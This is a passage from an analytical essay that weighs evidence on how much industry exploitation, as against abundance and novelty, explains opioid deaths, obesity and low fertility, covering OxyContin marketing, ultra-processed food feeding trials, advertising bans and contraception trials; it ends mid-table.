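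The persistence of the gap is better evidence for marketing. All five states had ended their triplicate rules by 2004, yet prescriptions to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, didn't jump afterward. Purdue kept visiting the doctors who prescribed most, and they were mostly in the other states. From 2013 to 2016, promotional payments to doctors for OxyContin were still 44% to 71% higher per resident in those states. But the gap could also have lasted because doctors kept the prescribing habits they had formed under the rules at the time of the launch. Figures on how Purdue divided its early marketing between states would have helped to settle this, but Alpert and colleagues had none.

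The comparison can't separate the effect of the marketing from that of the pill either, because states with more marketing also received more of a strong new drug that users could easily crush. If Purdue did not design the pill to be crushed, the harm from crushing came from novelty rather than exploitation, even though this case has an obvious exploiter. The 34% is best read as the effect of greater exposure to the whole launch, and the effect of marketing alone could be much smaller.

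Buying opioids across state lines would make the estimate of the launch's effect too low. Guth's Caltech thesis found that state monitoring programs lead some people to drive to another state for opioids. If Californians brought pills home from Nevada, the launch there caused some deaths in California, which narrowed the gap between the two states.

A comparison within states avoids some of these problems. Arteaga and Barone (2025), in *Republican Support and Economic Hardship*, used Purdue records showing that the company first concentrated on cancer pain and planned to expand to other pain in the same areas. So they used an area's cancer death rate in 1996 to measure its exposure to the marketing. An area whose rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas) had 61% more prescription opioid deaths by 2012, relative to the average before the epidemic.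 Cancer rates from 1976 did not predict opioid deaths in 1982–1994, before OxyContin existed, so areas with more cancer don't seem to be generally prone to overdoses.

Powell (2025), in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, however, sees little evidence that Purdue's efforts to move prescribers of its older cancer painkiller to OxyContin created notable differences between places. In any case, doctors in areas with more cancer were probably also more used to prescribing opioids, so comparing areas with more and less cancer doesn't fully separate marketing from supply.

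Both studies are still much more informative than a simple correlation between marketing and deaths, such as the one Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues (2019) looked for across US counties in *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality*. Purdue sent its representatives to heavy prescribers, so marketing and deaths would be correlated even if the visits had changed nothing.

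### Other opioids and other causes

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* calls the evidence of Alpert and colleagues "largely uninformative". It accepts that OxyContin accounts for some of the increase in deaths, but only as part of a broad rise in all prescription opioids from 1991 to 2012. The hydrocodone figures partly counter this objection, since a rise shared by both groups of states can't explain why they diverged. But the objection is serious for the 79% figure. Difference-in-differences removes whatever the two groups have in common, so it can't show how much of the shared rise came from OxyContin and how much from a general change in medical opinion about pain.

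Other researchers put more weight on demand. Dasgupta, Beletsky and Ciccarone (2018), in *Opioid Crisis*, argue that economic and social upheaval fundamentally fueled the epidemic, and that people used opioids as a refuge from trauma and hopelessness. Evans and Lieber use receipt of disability benefits as a measure of pain, and found that opioid shipments rose more in counties where more people received them. Both claims are compatible with a large effect of the launch, because a death may have required both the drug and a reason to take it.

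Powell reports that the launch disproportionately affected people without a college education, which fits an interaction of this kind. But hardship alone predicts the pattern poorly. Black Americans had long had worse economic outcomes than white Americans, yet their overdose death rate rose only modestly in the first wave of the crisis. Powell calls the launch a critical driver of many of the differences between groups, though "not necessarily sufficient".

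In 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin pill with one that was harder to abuse, in effect removing one of an exploiter's tools. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) reports that opioid consumption stopped rising that August and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. For each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one more heroin death.

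Users also replaced some of the old OxyContin with legal drugs. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* found that they switched to Opana ER, a similar prescription opioid, and that more of them moved to heroin when the maker of Opana ER changed that pill too. Guth found that users switched to generic oxycodone. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* adds that studies of the new OxyContin often ignore changes in the supply of other opioids, so they may attribute some deaths to the new pill that had another cause.

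The comparison of states suggests that the launch of the original pill in 1996 accounted for about a third of overdose deaths in most of the country, yet removing it in 2010 saved no lives on balance. Both results can be true because by 2010 many people were dependent on opioids and dealers were ready to sell them heroin, while in 1996 far fewer people were looking for a substitute. A study of a product's withdrawal years after its launch can therefore miss most of the harm the launch caused.

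### A checklist for published claims

These questions apply to any claim that an industry, or "modern life", caused a failure:

1. Does the study measure the failure itself? More prescriptions, sales or clicks are not yet more deaths, obesity or regret.
2. What is the alternative? "Without the industry" could mean without its products, without its low prices or only without its marketing.
3. Did anything else arrive at the same time? If prices fell or supply grew along with the marketing, the estimate covers all of them.
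4. Was the outcome already changing? A rise that began before the supposed cause arrived needs another explanation.
5. Where did people go when the product or practice disappeared? Only a total that includes the substitutes shows whether they were better off.
6. Did the study last long enough, and include enough people who affect one another, for the full effect to appear?
7. If the claim rests on company documents, is there separate evidence that the plan worked?
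8. If the claim blames modern life, which specific condition does it mean, and did anyone compare places that had that condition but no seller exploiting it?
9. Is the percentage a share of the level, of the rise or of the differences between people?

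## Obesity: abundance, energy density and engineered palatability

Obesity is the easiest of the three failures to study by experiment, because researchers can change what people eat and weigh what they leave on their plates. Here, the motivation to eat counts as failing when it harms health. The most useful comparison is with a world where food is equally cheap and plentiful but nobody exploits people's appetites. Any obesity that remained there would come from abundance, people's own cooking and other changes that nobody aimed at their appetites.

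### Less exercise or more food

Cars and desk jobs are also novelties that weren't designed to exploit evolved motivations. If they had caused most obesity, food companies' choice of recipes would hardly matter. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025), in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, tested this explanation with 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and people in industrialized countries. They measured how many calories people burned in ordinary life by tracking how quickly the rare isotopes in doubly labeled water left their bodies.

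People in richer economies burned more calories a day than people in poorer ones, mainly because their bodies were larger. After adjustment for body size, total expenditure was about 6% lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed. Most of that difference was in energy used at rest, and energy used for activity was not significantly lower.

Body fat differed far more than energy expenditure did. Men in the most developed group had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than hunter-gatherer men, but the largest difference in expenditure between economic groups would correspond to only about one point. Lower expenditure therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the extra fat associated with economic development.

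McGrosky and colleagues provisionally attribute most of the rest to diet. In the 25 populations with suitable data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations in the highest group of NOVA, which classifies foods by the extent and purpose of their processing. But populations that eat a lot of ultra-processed food also tend to have cheap food of every kind and a lot of food advertising, so this correlation can't separate the effects of abundance from those of exploitation.

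### Cheap calories and less cooking

Food came to take less time to prepare as well as less money to buy. *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (2003), by the economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro, uses the potato as its example. Americans once ate potatoes mostly boiled, baked or mashed, because making French fries at home meant peeling, cutting and frying. When factories could do this work and freeze the result, fries became a quick snack and Americans ate more potatoes. The economists found that the extra calories Americans ate came mainly from more frequent snacks, not bigger meals, which fits with food taking less effort to get.

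Freezers, vacuum packing and microwave ovens made all kinds of food easier to store and prepare. Their inventors were mostly trying to stop food from spoiling or to save people work, both of which buyers wanted, and the effect on appetite was largely unintended. When fries took half an hour to make, people often didn't bother, and that delay protected them from overeating, though nobody had planned it.

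Kevin Hall, who ran feeding experiments at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) until April 2025, puts more weight on farm policy. He told Liebman in an interview for the magazine *Nutrition Action* that governments encouraged farmers to produce a glut of calories because they feared famine. The United States now grows about 15,000 calories per person per day in corn, soy, wheat and rice alone, around six times what a person needs. Most of this becomes animal feed, biofuel or exports, but some supplies cheap ingredients for ultra-processed food. Nobody chose high-yield corn for its effect on how much people eat, so the glut itself is a clear example of unaimed novelty.

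Household budgets show a similar change. The nutrition scientist Gunter Kuhnle notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Perspective piece on ultra-processed foods* that the share of income spent on food has roughly halved in 60 years.

Abundance also makes it easier for sellers to exploit appetite. In an interview about the obesity epidemic published by CSPI, a US consumer group, companies are described as competing to make food as tasty as possible, and restaurants as serving larger portions, especially when ingredients are cheap. Larger portions are partly a result of cheap ingredients and partly a way to attract customers, so they reflect an interaction between abundance and exploitation.

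### Animals that gained weight

Advertisements don't persuade animals, so changes in their weight might show the effect of modern conditions without marketing. *Canaries in the coal mine* (Klimentidis et al., 2011) compiled the weights of more than 20,000 animals that lived with or near people in industrialized societies. The sample covered eight species in 24 populations, counting males and females separately, and included research monkeys, laboratory mice and rats, pet cats and dogs, and wild rats from Baltimore. Average weight rose over time in all 24 populations. If each trend had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all 24 moving in the same direction would have been about one in eight million.

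Some of these animals were exposed to exploiters. Pet-food companies test which recipes dogs and cats prefer, and city rats eat leftovers of food that companies developed for people. The research animals are more informative, because nobody made their standard feed tastier to sell more of it. But many of them could already eat as much as they liked at the start of the period, so growing abundance doesn't easily explain their weight gain either. Klimentidis and colleagues suggest that infections or chemicals that affect hormones may have contributed, and breeding or changes in the feed could also matter. These animals are therefore good evidence that populations can get heavier without a seller, but they don't provide much evidence that abundant food was the reason.

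### Plenty without much marketing

Planned economies offer a better comparison. In the mid-1980s, the World Health Organization's MONICA project measured risk factors for heart disease in dozens of populations. In Kaunas, in Soviet Lithuania, more than 40% of women aged 35 to 64 were obese, one of the highest rates among women in the project. Few of these women could have seen much commercial food advertising. They ate subsidized bread, fat and sugar, and much of their food was home-cooked.

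East Germany was similar, if less extreme. Its government kept staple foods cheap, and its television stopped carrying advertisements in the 1970s. Yet surveys around 1990 found that more than a fifth of East German adults were obese, a higher proportion than in West Germany. East Germans were not fully cut off from marketing, because most could watch West German television, but they could seldom buy the products it advertised.

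Western brands reached East German shops almost at once in 1990, creating what looks like an ideal experiment. *Non-separable time preferences, novelty consumption and body weight* (Dragone and Ziebarth, 2017) found that East Germans then ate more novel Western food and gained more weight than West Germans did. East Germans had not been short of calories before, so one possible explanation for the gain is the Western companies' skill in making and selling food.

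Reunification can't support that conclusion, because much else changed along with marketing. East Germans gained access to far more variety, including foods that had been scarce, and variety makes people eat more even without advertising. Many also lost physically demanding jobs and bought cars. Comparing them with West Germans removes changes that both groups shared, but these changes were much larger in the East. The extra weight therefore reflects the combined effect of the new economy. If novelty wears off, the first years would also overstate the lasting effect.

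Cuba kept its planned economy, so weight changes there are better evidence about the effects of plentiful food. *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden and cardiovascular mortality in Cuba 1980–2010* (Franco et al., 2013) describes what happened after Soviet support ended. Food and fuel became scarce, people walked and cycled more, and adults lost an average of 5.5 kilograms within about five years. When conditions improved, they regained the weight, and by 2010 more than half were overweight or obese, a higher share than before the crisis. Cuba still allowed very little commercial advertising. Tourism and imported food increased in the same years, so sellers may have had some influence, but the recovery in the food supply seems to explain most of the gain much better.

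### What people eat in feeding trials

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known feeding trial. The researchers kept 20 adults in a hospital ward for 28 days and gave each person ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for two weeks, in random order. They served participants about twice as many calories as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. They matched the two sets of meals for calories, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fiber.

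People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the first and lost 0.9 kilograms on the second, so the difference in intake seems to reflect both overeating on the first diet and undereating on the second. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same trial, therefore examines why people ate so few calories from the unprocessed meals, looking at how they chose among the parts of each meal, such as the meat and the salad.

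The trial deliberately left out much of what sellers do. As Hall explains in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day*, participants didn't pay for or prepare the food or know the brands. The 508-calorie gap therefore excludes any effect of advertising, price or convenience. Price would probably have widened the gap outside the hospital, since the ingredients for 2,000 calories a day cost $106 a week for ultra-processed meals and $151 for unprocessed ones.

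Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant. This counts against the idea that companies make people overeat by making food delicious, a point also made in another interview, CSPI's *Are ultraprocessed foods making us fat*. But the equal ratings don't show that the ultra-processed food was an ordinary stimulus, because Tinbergen judged a stimulus by the response it drew, and participants ate more of this food and ate it faster.

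Several differences between the diets could explain the result. The diets had the same energy density (calories per gram) overall, but only because the researchers dissolved fiber supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. Drinks do little to make people feel full, and without them the ultra-processed meals and snacks had about 85% more calories per gram. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein. If people eat until they get a fixed amount of protein, this difference could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

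The effect also varied. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, and in the second week of each diet the gap in daily intake was 459 calories. On the one day a week that participants spent in a sealed chamber, with a different menu, they ate nearly the same amount on both diets.

Trials elsewhere have also found that people eat more on ultra-processed diets, though the size of the effect varies. The nutrition scientist Marion Nestle (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, describes a Japanese trial in which people ate 813 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet. The researchers attributed the difference to less chewing.

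A British trial tested whether ultra-processed food still has an effect when it meets official dietary guidelines. Its 55 participants, who were overweight or obese, ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet at home for eight weeks each. According to Nestle (2025), they received about 4,000 calories of food a day and ate as much as they wanted. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that they lost 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. As Hall told Liebman, the minimally processed diet also had fewer calories per gram, so the trial doesn't show that processing made the difference.

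*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood (2025)* reports a trial that did match the energy density of its diets. Its 27 participants, aged 18 to 25, spent two weeks on a diet with 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none. The researchers gave them only as many calories as they needed, then let them eat freely from a buffet after each diet. The diets had no effect on how much the group as a whole ate at the buffet.

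In an exploratory analysis, participants aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet. Virginia Tech's *All you can eat* (2025) reports that they were also more likely to snack when not hungry. Younger people could be more susceptible, but a subgroup of such a small sample is weak evidence. Unlike Hall's trial, this one measured whether two weeks of ultra-processed food changed what people ate afterward, so it can't show how much they would have eaten if the ultra-processed meals had been unlimited.

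Texture affects how much people eat even when energy density and taste stay the same. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 Dutch adults two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed, one made up of foods people tend to eat slowly and the other of foods they tend to eat quickly. The diets had the same calories per gram, and participants liked them equally. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower diet, and the gap lasted the full two weeks. The slower diet also had less fat and more protein, but Forde and colleagues found that these differences didn't explain the result. Ingredients for the two diets cost almost the same, so a company could choose either texture without spending much more.

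### Hall's four diets

In his next trial, Hall tried to separate two properties of ultra-processed food, its energy density and its share of calories from hyperpalatable foods. Foods count as hyperpalatable when their combination of fat, sugar, salt or starch passes set thresholds linked to overeating. Participants spent a week on each of four diets, in varying order, and again ate as much as they wanted. The diets contained similar amounts of fat, carbohydrate, protein, sugar, fiber and salt.

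Hall, in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results for 18 people. The last column of the table is a reconstruction from the gaps on his chart:

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks | Extra calories eaten per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | 0 (baseline) |
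| Ultra-processed, both properties low | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | About 170 |
| Ultra-processed, only density high | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | About 800 |
| Ultra-processed, both properties high | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | About 1,000 |

The chart shows gaps of about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 calories. Nobody disputes that the largest is between the minimally processed diet and the diet with both properties high. The three smaller gaps add up to the largest (170 + 630 + 200 = 1,000), so the numbers fit if each smaller gap is the step from one row of the table to the next. This also agrees with Hall's statement to Liebman that people did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet with both properties low. Nestle reads the 630 as the gap between that diet and the ultra-processed diet with both properties high, but then no two of the four diets would differ by 170.

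On this reading, raising energy density added about 630 calories, raising the share of hyperpalatable food then added about 200, and other differences between minimally processed and ultra-processed food added the remaining 170. Chance could fairly easily have produced the two smaller gaps, so the interim results are compatible with hyperpalatable food having no effect or an effect considerably larger than 200 calories.

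The trial had no diet that was high in hyperpalatable food but low in density, so it can't reveal the interaction. Let *x* be the extra calories people would eat on that missing diet, compared with the minimally processed one. The interaction between density and hyperpalatable food is then

1,000 − 800 − *x* + 170 = 370 − *x*

If hyperpalatable food adds nothing when density is low, *x* is 170 and the interaction is 200. If it adds 200 calories there too, *x* is 370 and there is no interaction. How much of the extra intake is due to density depends on which is true, because lowering the density of the worst diet would cut intake by 830 calories in the first case and by 630 in the second. A Shapley division would also need data on the missing diet. Slides at the National Academies describe a lunch experiment by Lasschuijt and colleagues (2025) that tested all four combinations of fast or slow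 eating and high or low density. A similar design would include the diet missing from Hall's experiment.

The trial also doesn't show that density matters three times as much as palatability, because it nearly doubled density but raised the hyperpalatable share of calories only from 56%, in the minimally processed diet, to 74%. The 200 calories are therefore the effect of adding more hyperpalatable food to a diet that already had plenty. A diet with none might have reduced intake much further.

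How much each property contributed to the rise in obesity depends on how much it changed in real diets. *Change in hyper-palatable food availability in the US food system over 30 years* (Demeke et al., 2023) found that hyperpalatable foods rose from 49% of US foods in 1988 to 69% in 2018, an increase about as large as the contrast in Hall's trial. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction* reports that foods with more than 2 calories per gram rose from about 37% to 47% over the same decades, probably a much smaller change than the near-doubling in the trial. These percentages describe the foods on offer, not the calories people ate, but they suggest that density contributed less to the recent rise in obesity, relative to palatability, than the figures of 630 and 200 imply.

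The gaps can't last at their original size. Hall and co-authors published a rule in *The Lancet* in 2011 that an adult who eats 10 more calories every day eventually becomes about one pound heavier, and the larger body then burns the extra calories. A permanent gap of 1,000 calories a day would mean a difference of about 100 pounds, far more than the average weight gain in any country. People must adjust over months or years, and they may adjust to density and palatability at different speeds.

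The trial ended in August 2025. Its US trial registry entry, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, lists an enrollment of 66. In *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, an interview with the food technologists' society IFT, Hall says that the finished analysis agrees with the interim one in two respects. People overate on the ultra-processed diet when its energy density and palatability were both high, and lowering both prevented overeating even though the diet was still 80% ultra-processed. He gives no figures, so the interview doesn't change the interim estimates of how much density and palatability each contribute.

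Eating speed didn't differ between the four diets, although it had in 2019. Together with the Dutch trial, this suggests that soft food may lead people to overeat by eating too fast, while energy-dense food may give them too many calories even at normal speed.

### The argument about processing

Some nutrition scientists think ordinary food properties cause the effects that this research attributes to processing. In a June 2026 *Science* article, Faidon Magkos and colleagues reviewed five trials from the United States, Britain, Denmark and Japan. The University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* summarizes their argument. Ultra-processed foods tend to be soft, dense in calories, high in saturated fat and salt, and low in fiber and protein. Any food with those properties can lead to overeating or poor health, so the trials provide only weak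 support for a separate effect of processing. Magkos and colleagues recommend that policy focus on food that is nutritionally poor, high in calories and quick to eat.

Jules Griffin, one of the scientists who replied through the Science Media Centre, said it was unfair to fault the earlier trials for leaving out texture, because they had never set out to test it. He also defended the British trial. People often lose weight in nutrition studies whatever they eat, so researchers compare two diets, and participants lost more on the minimally processed one. He added that in large observational studies, people who eat more ultra-processed food still have a higher risk of disease after adjustment for sugar, salt, saturated fat and fiber.

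Kuhnle was more sympathetic to the article. He pointed out that a home-baked cake is also dense in calories, and said a British trial showed no difference between the two kinds of diet if both largely meet dietary recommendations. That is hard to reconcile with the trial's results, since its 55 participants lost twice as much weight on one diet as on the other. Sumanto Haldar emphasized that none of the trials lasted longer than eight weeks per diet, while obesity develops over years. Haldar and Kuhnle both declared past research funding from food companies.

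Magkos and colleagues are probably right that density and texture explain much of what the trials found, and Hall's low-density diet supports them. But if a company makes its bread soft because soft bread sells better, the company is still responsible for the texture that leads people to overeat. Griffin's point about observational studies doesn't settle whether sellers are responsible either, since an effect of processing that remained after every adjustment could still be unintended.

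### Did sellers aim at overeating?

Hall's own explanation for density favors unaimed novelty. Manufacturers dry food to preserve it, and the extra calories per gram are a side effect.

The test for an exploiter, however, depends on which variants a process keeps. Suppose two crackers have the same shelf life, and people eat more of the drier, denser one before they feel full. They'll finish the box sooner and buy another, and the shop will give that brand more space. Density would then spread because of its effect on eating, even if every manufacturer thought only about preservation. Evidence for this would be that denser products gained market share over others with the same shelf life. The feeding trials contain no such evidence.

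The term "hyperpalatable" exaggerates sellers' responsibility. Hall told IFT that it may be a misnomer, because the definition is based on combinations of nutrients and his participants didn't find meals with more hyperpalatable food any more pleasant. Oosterlinck and Segers likewise distinguish between measuring palatability by people's ratings and by ingredients. In Hall's trial, even the minimally processed diet got 53% of its calories from food that meets the definition. Home cooks have combined fat with salt or sugar for centuries, so a food can be hyperpalatable without any company having engineered it.

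Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, goes further and calls the concept circular, because it defines foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating and then explains the overeating by the foods' supposed tastiness. Ludwig, a specialist in obesity, thinks the main problem is that processing makes starch and sugar quick to digest. In an experiment he cites, volunteers ate two equally sweet meals with the same calories. Four hours after the meal with fast-digesting carbohydrate, they were hungrier, had lower blood sugar and showed more activity in a brain region involved in craving than after the other meal.

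A trial in *Nature Metabolism* provides some support for an effect after eating. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially more than a minimally processed meal with nearly the same nutrients. But people also burned slightly more calories after the ultra-processed meal, and a larger rise in insulin does not establish that the meal increases appetite or body weight.

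If Ludwig is right, a taste panel would miss the property that causes overeating, because hunger returns only after the tasting is over. A company that keeps selling whatever customers buy again could still select for that property without knowing why those products sell. So whether overeating comes from taste or metabolism doesn't settle whether anyone exploited it.

Ludwig also partly blames the government. In 1990, US health officials called on industry to offer at least 5,000 processed products with less fat. Manufacturers replaced the fat with starch and sugar, then used additives to restore the taste. Many of the new products had fewer calories per gram, yet obesity kept rising. This is a reasonable objection to treating energy density as the whole explanation, although people may have eaten the new products in addition to the old ones. It also shows that both government policy and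 commercial engineering can shape a single food, such as a fat-free cookie made to meet a government target and flavored according to a company's tests.

The most direct evidence that companies chose hyperpalatable products involves tobacco firms. Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds owned large food companies in the 1980s and 1990s, including Kraft, General Foods and Nabisco. *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Fazzino et al., 2023) compared foods from tobacco-owned companies with similar foods from other companies between 1988 and 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to be hyperpalatable because of their fat and salt, and 80% more likely to be hyperpalatable because of their carbohydrates and salt.

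The difference suggests that the tobacco firms selected for hyperpalatable foods in some way, but not necessarily by designing them in the laboratory. They may have bought brands that were already rich and salty, or spent their money on promoting those. By 2018, hyperpalatable foods were about equally common whether or not a tobacco firm had once owned the brand. Competitors may have copied a successful formula, as Akerlof and Shiller's argument would predict, or the whole industry may have been moving the same way for other reasons. Fazzino and colleagues didn't measure anyone's weight, so even proof that the firms intended to increase sales would not show how much obesity the foods caused.

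Lawsuits may bring out better evidence. In *What Big Food really doesn’t want you to know about ultra-processed snacks*, Ong (2026) describes a lawsuit by Bryce Martinez, who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease by age 16. He accused 11 food companies of deliberately engineering addictive products and marketing them to children. In December 2025, San Francisco's city attorney also sued several food companies and, as Ludwig reports, alleged an "intent of hacking human biological instincts". In *Beyond false dichotomies in ultra processed food policy*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt also argue that ultra-processed foods are products of addictive engineering, which they trace to the methods of the tobacco industry. These are accusations rather than findings. Internal records could show that companies tested for overeating, but researchers would still need sales or feeding data to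 separate the effect of those tests from the effect of cheap, convenient food.

### Restrictions on advertising

Advertising is easier to classify than density. Companies try out advertisements, keep those that sell, and profit whether or not the customer gains weight.

Chile introduced one of the strictest laws on food marketing in 2016. The law required black warning labels on products high in calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat, limited their marketing to children, and banned them from schools. *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling, marketing, and sales in schools* (Taillie et al., 2021) compared household purchases with a projection of earlier trends. Households bought about 24% fewer calories from products that required a label than projected, but only 3.5% fewer calories overall, partly because they bought more of other products.

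The smaller number is the relevant one for obesity. It reflects both the labels and the marketing limits, so the limits alone probably achieved less. Some companies also changed their recipes to avoid a label, so the law altered the food too. But Chile didn't ban advertising to adults, and children who had already seen years of advertisements may have kept their preferences, so the long-term effect of growing up without such marketing could be larger than 3.5%.

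In 2019, London's transport authority provided a narrower test by banning advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar on its network. Yau and colleagues (2022) compared households in London with households in the north of England, and estimated that the average London household bought about 1,000 fewer calories a week from such products than it would have without the ban, a reduction of 6.7%. Purchases rose in both places, but by less in London. The effect seems large for a ban that left television, websites and shops untouched, so some of it may reflect other differences between London and the north. Data on purchases of unhealthy products also can't establish whether people ate fewer calories in total.

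Since January 2026, the United Kingdom has also banned advertisements for less healthy food on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online media. Companies can still advertise a brand if they don't show a less healthy product. Any effect on adult obesity would take years to appear. A small early effect could mean either that advertising matters little or that companies have moved their spending to brand advertising and price promotions.

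### How much is due to exploitation?

No single estimate of exploitation's share has good support, because nobody has measured how much people eat when food is equally cheap, convenient and varied but hasn't been selected for how well it sells. In Hall's trial, the share depends on which properties of the food came from that selection. If sellers had selected only for hyperpalatable combinations, exploitation would account for about 200 of the 1,000 extra calories, or 20%. If selection by sales had also produced the high energy density, the share would rise to 83%. If the combinations had come from home cooking and the energy density from preservation, it might be close to zero.

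Evidence from planned economies roughly rules out the top of that range. More than a fifth of East German adults were obese around 1990, compared with about 40% of US adults today. If East Germany fairly represents abundance with little exploitation, exploitation accounts for at most half of the present US level. The actual share would be lower, because some of the difference between the countries comes from American food being more convenient and varied than East German food was.

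A comparison within Germany gives a smaller estimate of the harm done by sellers. A national survey in 2008–2011 found that about 24% of adults were obese, only slightly more than in East Germany two decades earlier, although the whole country by then had Western brands and advertising. But Germans' diets had also become healthier in some ways, which may have hidden some of the harm.

Exploitation therefore probably accounts for less than half of the current level of obesity, though its share is unlikely to be zero, since restrictions on marketing do seem to change what people buy. Its share of the rise since the 1970s could be considerably larger, because food was already plentiful in rich countries by then. Plenty and convenience are the leading explanation for the rest, but the evidence from laboratory animals suggests that something else in modern conditions may also contribute.

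## Low fertility: contraception, changed incentives and cultural influence

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, so it seems the obvious reason why people in rich countries have so few. Colleran lists this explanation as "adaptive lag" in a table of evolutionary hypotheses. On this view, natural selection never shaped human minds to choose the best family size, because sex used to lead to children anyway. If this explanation is complete, low fertility is mainly a result of self-directed search, since people wanted contraception and worked to get it.

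The hypothesis predicts that births fall when people get contraceptives and don't fall much before that. Reproductive fitness is the natural standard for testing it, usually measured by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if the current year's birth rates held throughout her life. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) compares six rich countries, including the United States, Japan and Norway. In all six, the rate is below replacement level and at least 40% lower than in 1955.

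### Free contraceptives in Burkina Faso

The best test of the first prediction is a randomized trial with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso, where women had 4.8 children on average in 2018 (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025, *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*). According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, married women in the areas surrounding 50 randomly chosen health centers got vouchers that paid the full cost of family planning, while those near another 50 got vouchers for 10% off the price. The vouchers were valid for three years, and 70% of women offered the full subsidy accepted it.

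Women with free contraception had as many births as the others, and the trial was large enough to rule out even a modest reduction. There was no effect even among women who had said they couldn't afford contraceptives.

About 92% of the women wanted more children, and many wanted six. Yet 40% had also reported an "unmet need" for contraception, which usually means that a woman wants to delay or avoid pregnancy but isn't using anything to prevent it. In this trial, reporting an unmet need poorly predicted what the women would do, though governments often treat the figure as a count of women who would have fewer children if contraceptives were cheaper.

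The trial measured the effect of making contraceptives free for women who could already buy them, 31% of whom were already using them. It doesn't show what would happen if all contraceptives disappeared, even in Burkina Faso.

### Births that fell before the pill

The second prediction fails too. French births began to fall in the late 18th century, and by 1900 French women had fewer than three children on average. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal, which needs no invention. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* dates the start of the decline in most other European countries to the latter half of the 19th century, long before the pill. The decline is puzzling to a biologist because living standards were rising at the time, and animals usually reproduce more when they have more resources.

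By the 1930s several European countries, including Sweden and England, had birth rates below replacement. Couples there had condoms, diaphragms, withdrawal and illegal abortion, but the pill was decades away. Japan is an even clearer case of low fertility without the pill, which it did not approve for contraception until 1999. By then its total fertility rate was already about 1.3.

This shows that people could have small families with fairly crude birth control if they wanted to enough, but not that they could have done so without any.

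### Where access did lower births

In other places, better access to contraception has reduced births. The economist Martha Bailey studied US counties that received federally funded family planning programs at different times between 1964 and 1973. She estimated that the programs reduced childbearing among poor women by 19% to 30%. Because most women were not poor and many already had contraceptives, the programs accounted for only a small part of the national decline after the baby boom.

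In Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, health workers began visiting married women at home in 1977 and offering them a choice of contraceptives. The program covered about half of 141 villages. By 1982, fertility was about 15% lower in the covered villages than in the rest, and the gap lasted until at least 1996. Home visits probably mattered a great deal, because many women could not easily travel to a clinic alone. But the visits may also have persuaded some women to want fewer children, so easier access to contraceptives may not explain the whole gap.

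A second trial in Burkina Faso makes the result of Dupas and colleagues harder to interpret. *The Media or the Message?* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021) reports a test of a family planning campaign on eight randomly chosen local radio stations, while eight others kept their usual programs. The campaign ran for two and a half years, with short spots ten times a day and three phone-in shows a week. Use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points, from a base of 29.5%. Women aged 29 to 49 were 10% less likely to have given birth in the last year of the study.

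A radio campaign lowered births in a country where free contraceptives had not. One explanation is that fear was a bigger obstacle than price. Women in campaign areas were 35% less likely to say that modern methods can make a woman sterile. Someone who believes that and wants another child later won't take the pill even if it is free. Chance may also have played a part, since the trial had only 16 stations and births fell in one age group.

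The distinction between means and motive best fits all these cases. Contraception is a means of having fewer children. It has little effect on how many children a couple has if they want six, but a couple who want two can use it to get much closer to that number than they could with withdrawal.

| | Few people want small families | Many people want small families |
|---|---|---|
| **Only crude methods** | Europe before the decline: many births | 19th-century France: a slow fall |
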